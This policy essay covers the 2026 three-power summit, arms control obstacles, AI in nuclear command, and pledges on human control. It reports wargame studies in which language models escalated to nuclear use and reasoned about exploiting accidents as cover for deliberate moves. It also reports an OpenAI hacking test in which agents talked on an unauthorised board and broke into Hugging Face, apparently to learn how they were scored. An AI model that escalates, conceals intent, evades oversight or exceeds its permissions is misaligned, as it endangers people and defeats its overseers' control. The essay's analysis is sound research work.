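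Trump was the most enthusiastic. He told NBC that the summit was "a 12" on a scale of zero to ten, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In his opening remarks he had spoken of cutting the number of nuclear weapons as well as the risk of their use, which went further than the declaration. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, called it a "peace summit" and a landmark. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026) reports his praise at length but does not mention the nuclear dialogue. In a fuller Korean-language account from Xinhua, Wang promised that China would maintain working-level contact to carry out what the leaders had agreed.

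Putin was franker than either. He told reporters that nobody but God knew what would happen next. He thought the leaders had reached "if not an agreement, then a mutual understanding" on several subjects, and said that partly implemented agreements were better than none. He listed the spread of nuclear weapons among the subjects the three had discussed, but not the dialogue on nuclear risks. He was most pleased by an unscripted discussion after the prepared speeches, which he said hardly anyone had expected. The Russian nationalist weekly Zavtra reprinted the transcript of his remarks.

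Ryabkov lowered expectations further the next day, saying the summit might become "a certain starting point" but there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with Washington alone or among the three countries. On 25 November Putin's foreign policy aide, Yuri Ushakov, said the three foreign ministries would continue work on what the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. Ryabkov was answering a question about arms control, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti, so the two statements need not conflict. Moscow can rule out negotiations on limits for now and still send officials to discuss accidents and warnings. No government seems to have announced a date or named a delegation by early December.

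Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but wanted action rather than rhetoric. Other critics objected to the leaders Trump met. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre, told Reuters that Putin had gained credibility and escaped pariah status, while Trump got "a photo opportunity he didn't need". Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the US Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". Eyal is probably right that Putin gained the most on the day. Whether Washington got anything in return depends on a dialogue that has not started. The three leaders may also have learned something from their unscripted conversation, but outsiders can't know what.

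### Linkage to Taiwan and Ukraine

Linkage means making talks on one issue conditional on the other side's conduct on a different issue. All three governments have practised it, and each has complained when others did. The United States broke off the dialogue with Russia over Ukraine in 2022, but a year later it argued that nuclear risks were too serious to tie to the war. Russia first objected to linking the two and later did so itself.

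The argument for linking nuclear talks to other disputes is that holding talks sends a political signal. A Western government that met Russian officials days after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine would have seemed to tolerate the war. China argues that the United States can't ask for trust while arming Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. American officials answer that US law requires them to provide Taiwan with defensive weapons, and that a false alarm would be as dangerous for China as for the United States. The American answer is stronger for launch notices and hotlines than for arms control as a whole. A launch notice doesn't free any resources, but a treaty might free American money and attention for a conflict over Taiwan, so China has some reason to ask how the United States would use them.

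During the Cold War, talks often continued while each side armed the other's enemies. On 8 May 1972 Richard Nixon announced that American forces were mining North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships unloaded. Leonid Brezhnev received him in Moscow two weeks later, and they signed the first strategic arms agreements. From September 1986 Afghan fighters shot down Soviet aircraft with American Stinger missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev still came to Washington in December 1987 to sign the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

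Other talks did not survive, as the table shows.

| Talks | Broken off | By whom and over what | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet strategic arms talks, about to open | August 1968 | United States, over the invasion of Czechoslovakia | November 1969 |
| US-Soviet talks on missiles in Europe | November 1983 | Soviet Union, over new US missiles there | March 1985, in wider talks |
| US-Russian strategic stability dialogue | February 2022 | United States, over the invasion of Ukraine | Not by early December 2026 |
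| US-China arms control talks | July 2024 | China, over US arms sales to Taiwan | Not by early December 2026 |

Talks went ahead in 1972 and 1987 even though one side was arming the other's enemy, but invasions by Soviet and Russian troops stopped them in 1968 and 2022. The kind of provocation does not fully explain the difference, however. Brezhnev badly wanted the United States to recognize the Soviet Union as an equal, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, so each accepted a humiliation to get an agreement. In 2024 Beijing wanted nothing comparable from the talks, so it could cancel them in protest without losing much.

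These breaks did harm. The United States first flight-tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads in August 1968, the same month that the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the first talks. When negotiators met 15 months later, the country was close to deploying them, and a ban had become much harder to get. The Pentagon wanted these missiles, though, and might well have prevented a ban anyway. The Soviet walkout of 1983 came less than two weeks after the exercise Able Archer, so the two governments lost their regular nuclear talks soon after some officers on both sides had been most nervous. Both Cold War breaks lasted about 15 or 16 months, while the break between Washington and Moscow that began in 2022 has lasted more than four and a half years.

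### Unequal arsenals

The American nuclear stockpile is about six times the size of China's, and the Russian one about seven times. China has long held that both countries must make deep cuts before it will join them in arms control. In 2020 the United States and China each made a public gesture about Chinese participation without meaning to start a negotiation. At US-Russian talks in Vienna, an American envoy put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs to show that China was missing. A few weeks later Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would gladly take part "the next day" if the United States came down to its level, which he knew Washington would not do.

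China's position reflects its vulnerability as well as a concern for fairness. In 2020 Wu Riqiang, the Tsinghua University scholar who thinks Beijing puts secrecy ahead of reassurance, published a model of Soviet and American first strikes on China's forces at several dates between 1984 and 2010. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate had improved but was still far from assured. For most of its nuclear history, he argues, China relied on attackers being unsure whether they could destroy every missile. An equal percentage cut would seem much more dangerous to a government in that position than to its rivals. If all three countries halved their stockpiles, the United States would still have 1,850 warheads, while China would have 310 and perhaps only a handful left after an attack.

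Washington replies that China's arsenal is growing while the American and Russian arsenals are roughly stable. SIPRI's estimate of China's warheads has almost doubled since 2020, from 320 to 620. A treaty that left China out would also revive the complaint against New START that the United States could not deter both Russia and China at once. This is a fair concern, but waiting for China has so far left the United States with no limits on Russia's arsenal either.

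Beijing restated its demand in a white paper in November 2025. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi left it out of his remarks in Shenzhen. He said only that the world should eventually ban and destroy nuclear weapons completely. The omission may mean little, since a host who wants a harmonious summit may avoid an awkward subject. Trump's account suggests that China still makes the demand. That morning he told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they answer, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?"

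If Trump accurately reported China's request for the United States to cut 2,000 warheads, it may be more interesting than Xi's silence, because negotiators can bargain over a number. Taking that many from the American stockpile would leave about 1,700, still nearly three times China's present total. The cut would be slightly larger than the whole American reserve in storage, and Trump called it "a hard thing". But the United States also has about 1,340 retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. If those counted, scrapping them would meet two-thirds of the request. Nobody has said publicly which warheads the Chinese meant, or whether they meant the figure seriously.

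Russia does not want to press China to join arms control talks. Peskov said in September that China's position on joining had not changed, according to the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty. Two days before the summit, he told reporters that Russia viewed that position "with understanding", according to RIA Novosti. Russia loses little by accepting China's position, which gives it an argument for talks with the United States alone.

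China's demand for cuts is not a reason to refuse talks on risk reduction, since the smaller power gains at least as much as the larger one from avoiding a mistaken attack. The demand therefore doesn't block what the presidents promised in Shenzhen, although China's complaint about "seatbelts for speeders" still might.

### Missile defence

Missile defences threaten a small arsenal more than a large one. To use invented arsenal sizes, suppose a first strike destroys nine-tenths of a country's long-range warheads. A country with 300 would have 30 left, and a country with 1,500 would have 150. If the attacker has 44 interceptors, the number the United States long kept in Alaska and California, and fires four at each incoming warhead, it can stop at most 11. That is more than a third of the smaller country's remaining warheads but less than a tenth of the larger country's.

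| | Survive the first strike | Get past 44 interceptors | Get past 120 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with 300 warheads | 30 | 19 | 0 |
| Country with 1,500 warheads | 150 | 139 | 120 |

With 120 interceptors, the smaller country can no longer retaliate at all, while the larger one has lost little. On these assumptions, the smaller country would need 490 warheads instead of 300 to get 19 through again, so it would take 190 more warheads to offset 76 more interceptors. In practice, interceptors miss and missiles carry decoys, so the defence would do worse than this, but a cautious planner in Beijing has to assume that it might work.

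The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in 1972 and limited their missile defences by treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to defend the country against small attacks from states such as North Korea. For years American officials told Moscow and Beijing that US missile defences were not aimed at them. Trump's January 2025 order for a much larger shield, later named Golden Dome, makes that assurance hard to repeat because it lists "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries among those the shield should stop. Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilising in a joint statement that May. The United States argues that a government should defend its people if it can, and that Russia and China are building defences too.

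This is probably the most solid obstacle to limits on warheads, since neither Moscow nor Beijing will fix the size of its force without knowing what defences it must get past. Ryabkov seems to have meant something similar when he said after the summit that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone, given the new kinds of weapon now appearing. This obstacle need not block smaller agreements. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev made every nuclear agreement depend on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme, and the summit collapsed. The following February he separated the missiles in Europe from the other issues, and the two governments had a treaty within ten months, even though Reagan had not given up his programme.

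### British and French weapons

Britain has about 225 nuclear warheads and France about 290. Moscow argues that these should count because both countries are American allies and would fight on the same side. Their combined total of about 515 is not far below China's, so it is difficult for Washington to insist that China's arsenal is large enough to matter while theirs is not. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would add warheads and stop publishing the total, which helped Russia's argument.

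Britain and France reply that their forces are independent, small and intended only as a last resort, and that the powers with thousands of warheads should cut first. China makes nearly the same argument. The best US answer is that China is expanding its arsenal much faster than Britain or France and is not bound to Russia by a treaty alliance, as they are to the United States, so the cases differ in more than size.

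The Soviet Union made the same demand in the early 1980s. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov offered to reduce Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to 162, the number of British and French missiles by Moscow's count. Washington refused. Gorbachev dropped the demand in 1986, when reaching an agreement mattered more to him. Moscow may treat it as a bargaining position again, and there are some signs that Western positions are shifting. Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, said on 16 November that a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti. Vesti, citing the Financial Times, reported that European governments were considering talks with Russia about limits on some missile deployments and about Cold War-style measures to manage risks. The Shenzhen text does not mention British and French weapons. The promised dialogue has three members, all of which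 already meet Britain and France in the P5 process.

### The testing allegations

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. China denied it and accused Washington of looking for an excuse to resume its own tests. In October 2025, Trump had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States, China and Russia all signed the 1996 treaty that bans nuclear explosions, but only Russia ratified it, and it withdrew its ratification in 2023.

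The public evidence gives outsiders no good reason to be confident in either side of the dispute. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said that a station had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes or more of conventional explosive. These events were far smaller, and the organisation could not determine their cause from its data alone. Washington may have better intelligence that it has not released.

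The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials have met quietly during 2026, on the sidelines of larger gatherings, to discuss the allegation. Neither government has published what they said. Beijing was still refusing formal nuclear talks at the time, so the accusation apparently gave it a reason to talk that a general invitation had not. The meetings also followed Washington's announcement in December 2025 of about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, much more than the sales over which China had stopped talks in 2024.

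Scientists have settled a dispute of this sort before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a treaty limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests, and Soviet officials said the Americans were misreading their seismographs. In 1988 Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada with their own instruments, and American scientists measured one at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The measurements improved both sides' estimates, and the treaty came into force two years later. China and the United States could not repeat this without setting off an explosion, but each could let the other put sensors near its test site. Both would then be admitting foreigners to a sensitive place. A Chinese refusal would not prove the allegation, since Beijing has many other reasons to keep visitors away.

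### Domestic politics

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. New START passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, with the support of 13 Republicans, but such majorities have become rare. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and many of them favour arms control, but Schumer's reaction to Shenzhen suggests they might oppose an agreement between Trump and Putin. Republicans who thought New START too generous to Russia could join them. A president can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, as earlier presidents did for the 1963 hotline and the 1988 launch notices. A successor can drop such an agreement more easily than a treaty, although those two have lasted for decades.

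Putin complained in Shenzhen that the counterweights in the American political system, rather than Trump, made Washington look inconsistent from outside. Putin does not face the same domestic checks, but the war in Ukraine is an obstacle to talks. At the same press conference, he threatened "much more painful" retaliation for attacks on the Crimean bridge. A Western government that agreed to nuclear talks right after this threat would have had to justify the decision at home.

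The main division in China is between the foreign ministry, which conducts arms control talks, and the Central Military Commission, which controls the weapons. Diplomats may know little about how the forces operate or lack permission to discuss it. Xi could overcome this with an order, but he has removed many of the senior officers who would have to carry it out. If the Shenzhen dialogue begins, a Chinese delegation that included officers from the missile force could discuss how staff at China's warning centres would interpret an American launch. Diplomats on their own would probably have to refer the question back to Beijing.

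## Pledges to keep AI from deciding on nuclear use

An American or Chinese officer explaining how a warning centre interprets a launch would increasingly have to explain its software too. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, already uses AI to interpret the data it collects. No government publicly proposes to let an AI system order a nuclear strike, and Perry World House observes that governments have found the idea fairly easy to disavow. But AI could also mislead the person who gives the order, and most of the pledges do not cover that risk.

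### Where AI can enter nuclear command

AI could do useful work in every part of NC3 and could go wrong in every part.

| Part of NC3 | What AI could do | How an error could reach a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pick out missiles in satellite and radar data | It labels a research rocket or reflected sunlight as a missile |
| Warning | Combine many sensors into one estimate | Officers see a confident figure but not the conflicting readings behind it |
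| Decision support | Summarise a crisis and rank the responses | The list leaves out waiting, or telephoning the other side |
| Targeting | Find mobile missiles and submarines | Planners think a first strike would destroy more than it would |
| Communications | Route, translate and authenticate messages | A false or garbled message passes as a real report or order |

Nobody has detected a real nuclear missile attack, so an AI system would have to learn what one looks like from tests and simulations. When a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays in 1979, officers rejected it because the satellites and radars showed nothing. An AI system trained on such simulations might have classified the display as typical of an attack. AI could also have helped, for instance by matching the missile tracks to a stored test within seconds.

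Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, makes officers more likely to pass on an error. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The decision to fire was under human control, but the crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

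A more reliable system may make the bias worse. Stanislav Petrov had good reason to doubt the Soviet satellites in 1983, because they had been in service for only a year. An officer whose AI system has been right for ten years has much less reason to doubt it when it is wrong.

AI can also make one piece of evidence look like two. In the earlier worked example, an alarm raised the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to 16.1%. Suppose an AI system then analyzes the same sensor data and reports that an attack is likely. The report adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 16.1%. If an officer treats it as independent confirmation as strong as the alarm, the odds of an attack rise from 19:99 to 361:99, or a 78.5% chance.

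If AI shortened the analysis of an alarm by three minutes, a president who now has three to seven minutes to decide could have six to ten, but commanders could instead use the saved time to respond sooner. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that a faster pace may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. His concern about errors in the plans is justified, because a leader with a few minutes can only choose among options that people or software prepared long before.

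### What is known of each country's use

The United States has disclosed the most, but still little. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in October 2024 that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". The present commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Neither statement identifies the systems, so the AI could be used to process missile warnings or maintenance records.

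China publishes less. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters article, cites researcher Lora Saalman, who sees signs that both China and the United States are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. China is still building its early-warning system, so its engineers can include AI from the start instead of fitting it into 1970s equipment. There is no public evidence of how far they have done so.

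Public evidence on AI in Russia's nuclear command is thinner still, but Russia has the best-known example of automation. The Soviet Union brought a system called Perimeter into service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then registered nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire all remaining nuclear weapons. Russian commanders have said that it still works. Perimeter predates modern AI and leaves the launch decision to the officers, but they would be acting on an automated assessment that their superiors were dead.

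### What governments have promised

| Date | Governments | What people must control | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Joint written paper |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | United States, China | AI in general | China's written account |
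| November 2026 | United States, China | "Major" military actions | An American minister's television interview |

In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the warning and advice that reach a leader. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked Russia and China to make the same commitment. That December, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

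Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached their understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the American text, which affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision but not the information used to make it. But it was the first such statement in which China had joined the United States, and both governments put it in writing.

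China's account of Xi's meeting with Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026 included a general statement that "AI must be kept under human control". The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

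These are three different promises. A rule for any military decision would cover an air defence gun that picks its own targets, while a rule for major operations would not. Being "involved" is also weaker than being in control, since a person who watches a screen is involved. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In December, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted China's account, which again used the general phrase that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

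Bessent had just come back from the meeting and had no obvious reason to invent the agreement, so the presidents probably did discuss something like it. If he reported it correctly, it covers more than nuclear weapons, unlike the 2024 statement. But there is no available text showing what China promised, and the 2024 statement remains the firmest pledge the two countries have.

### The three-way pledge that did not appear

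Russia might have joined them. On 11 November, eight days before the Shenzhen summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The newspaper's sources said negotiators had turned to AI in nuclear command because bigger subjects, including Ukraine and the Korean peninsula, were mostly off the agenda.

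The presidents' declaration does not mention AI. In the clause-by-clause account in Croucher (2026), *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, the closest the declaration comes is the promised dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association lists the subjects of the meeting, based on a Chinese summary and Vladimir Putin's press conference, and AI is not among them. Ukraine and Korea are, so either the leaders strayed from what their officials had prepared or the report was wrong about the agenda.

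No government has explained the omission. The South China Morning Post made a similar forecast before Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The two leaders announced no such pledge at that meeting, but they agreed on the sentence about nuclear decisions a year later. The report of November 2026 may likewise describe real talks that needed more time, and the three governments could return to the subject if their nuclear dialogue begins.

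*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts Russia among seven nuclear-armed states that have said "in some form" that humans will keep control of decisions on nuclear use, but a Russian text as specific as those of 2022 and 2024 is hard to find. In UN debates, Russia has generally argued that existing international law is enough for military AI and has opposed new obligations. It may also be reluctant to describe Perimeter, whose value depends on rivals believing that it would work even if Russia's leaders were dead. If the report is right, agreeing to discuss AI in nuclear command with Washington and Beijing would be a real change for Russia.

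### How the three voted at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command in late 2025. It demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. According to the United Nations, the committee vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against, along with Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and three states without nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it abstained.

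The United States, Britain and France thus rejected a demand much like their own promise of three years earlier. The wording gave them some grounds, since the resolution covers all of NC3 while the 2022 paper covers only critical actions. The text the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is hard to reconcile with these governments' reliance on nuclear deterrence.

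Washington also objects to the forum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's complaint that a companion resolution on military AI in general started down "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The votes are therefore better evidence of who these governments think should write the rules than of whether they would let AI launch nuclear weapons.

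### What the pledges leave out

The 2024 statement would allow an AI system to detect an attack, estimate its size, recommend retaliation and draft the order, provided that a person approved the last step. All the errors in the table above could occur without any country violating it. The 2022 promise goes further by covering actions "critical to informing" a decision, but its signatories have not said which actions those are. It might not cover a system that filters satellite images long before an alarm.

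None of the pledges specifically forbids AI-run attacks on the other side's NC3. Such an attack might begin without any order, if an AI system built for cyber operations exceeded its instructions, and the victim could have minutes to decide whether its rival was trying to blind it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai goes further and would prohibit autonomous attacks on those systems outright. Both took part in a US-China expert dialogue whose work feeds into official talks, but neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne reported them in September. (Washington and Beijing do plan a channel for reporting AI accidents.)

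Jiang also wants a shared definition of human control, because without one the two countries could use the same words for different degrees of automation. Control could mean that a person must give each order, that a person watches and can stop the machine, or that a person sets the rules beforehand and the machine applies them. For example, Russia could say that Perimeter meets even the strictest definition, because officers in the bunker launch the rockets. An American might answer that those officers control very little, because they see only what the system shows them and have orders to act on it.

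There is also no way to verify the pledges. Satellites can count silos and inspectors can count covered warheads, but nothing similar exists for software. An inspector would have to trace warning data from the sensors to the leader, and would learn what an attacker needs to know. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off in which inspections thorough enough to catch cheating reveal too much, and it is about as severe here as it can be. Even an honest demonstration would soon be out of date, since a government can install different software the next day.

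Part of the pledge might be easier to demonstrate. A government could let visitors see that crews must turn keys or enter codes by hand to launch a missile, without revealing its software. That would be some evidence that humans control the execution of a launch order, as long as no second route bypassed the keys. It would not show how AI was used in warning or advice, which could mislead the person turning the key.

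### AI models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

The pledges allow AI to advise, so it would be useful to know what advice it would give. Researchers have begun to test this by having language models play a leader or an adviser in an invented crisis. In the most detailed test, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

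On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline within the story.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out attack occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less violent move, and the game's accident rule, which sometimes replaces a move with a more violent one, turned it into an all-out attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent eased off only a quarter of the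 time.

The accidents in the games are the most relevant to hotlines, because only the side that had one knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the models' reasoning sometimes treated the other side's ignorance as an advantage. According to Claude's reasoning, an accidental escalation might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini's plan was to exploit a false reputation for recklessness that it had gained from an accident. By contrast, Lyndon Johnson explained to Moscow in 1967 why American aircraft were in flight.

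GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. The deadlines came with particular storylines, however, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

The game's rules probably account for much of the violence. In each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. Escalating was therefore a good way to play, and it had no real-world consequences. The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often the same models would recommend nuclear use to a real government.

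Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a different study design and found far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country in charge and the wording to produce 9,514 questions. Eight American and Chinese models answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22%.

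Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how nuclear use is counted. In Payne's games, the two players together made an average of about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one use would occur in 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%, of games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way one escalation provoked another.

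Inconsistent answers may be the more troubling result for a model used as an adviser. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and 10% when the United States was. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different doctrines, but Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to compare it with. They also gave the models no option to send a private message or ask for more information. When they let the models reject the listed answers in a sample of arms control questions, 14 of 24 responses did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

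Language can also change the advice models give. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a country that had already armed its nuclear weapons and faced an opponent with none. The exercise varied only in language, and according to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game.

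Two studies from 2024 led to this work. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis and found, in Payne's summary, that the models were considerably more aggressive. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and the companies behind Payne's three models have since released newer ones.

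None of these studies tests a president with an AI adviser, or a military system with its own data and instructions. But they show that a model's advice can change when there is a deadline, when the language is different or when the same question is asked again. An official who asks once and gets a confident answer cannot tell that the next answer might have been different, and would not learn this from a pledge about the final decision.

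### Whether an uncheckable pledge still helps

One objection is that a government planning to automate its nuclear forces would sign anyway. A pledge that requires no sacrifice and that nobody can verify should hardly change what a rival believes. It could even do harm if leaders took it as a reason to stop worrying about the AI-based warning systems and advice it does not cover.

The objection is weaker here than for most promises between rivals. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if its own software starts a war by mistake, so each has reason to keep the promise even without an inspector. A government that automated retaliation to frighten its enemies would also want them to know. Payne cites survey research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that promises human control gives up some of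 that advantage, so its denial of automation is a little more believable than a denial of an attack.

Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, is a counterexample. The Soviet Union kept it secret, and the outside world learned of it only in 1993. One explanation is that it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful alarm knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. A government with that motive could automate retaliation in secret and still sign a pledge.

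The pledge may do more good inside a government than between governments. An officer or engineer asked to remove a human step can cite the president's agreement. This effect depends on a written text, so the missing document from November 2026 matters more than it might seem. The effect is probably also stronger in the United States, where Congress can question commanders about a public commitment, than in China or Russia.

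Lonergan argues that the American and Chinese efforts on AI are better understood as confidence-building measures than as arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification and do not restrain either side's technology. Judged that way, a vague pledge is useful if it leads to something more specific. Perry World House is fairly hopeful about this. It argues that militaries absorb AI slowly, so an agreement made now would not be obsolete within months. Much of the technology is commercial, so governments could also refer to public testing standards without opening secret programmes.

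The three governments could begin by defining "human control", which would reveal no secrets. The five recognised nuclear powers have already compiled a glossary of nuclear terms, and the definition would be an obvious addition. The United States, China and Russia could then each state whether a person compares the raw readings from separate sensors before a warning reaches the country's leader. Outsiders could not check the answers, but an officer in Washington, Moscow or Beijing would at least know what to ask if a screen showed an attack.

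## A US-China channel for AI incidents

An AI system could cause a crisis between two nuclear powers without being part of either one's nuclear command. In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

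Both companies are American, so no foreign government had to guess who was behind the break-in. If the agents had entered a Chinese network, the Chinese government would have seen hundreds of coordinated intrusions from an American data centre, and might well have suspected the US government. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the incident as a reason for the US and China to keep talking. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

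### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a press report that draws on accounts from four people who attended the talks. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought a large delegation and had high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic.

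The two delegations came for different purposes. Officials from the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and the State Department led the American side. A foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side, supported by officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as another way to steady the relationship, similar to earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

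By May 2026, American worries had become less hypothetical. Before Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing that month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had warned that AI could be used to attack American banks on a large scale. This may help explain why the Treasury took over a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva.

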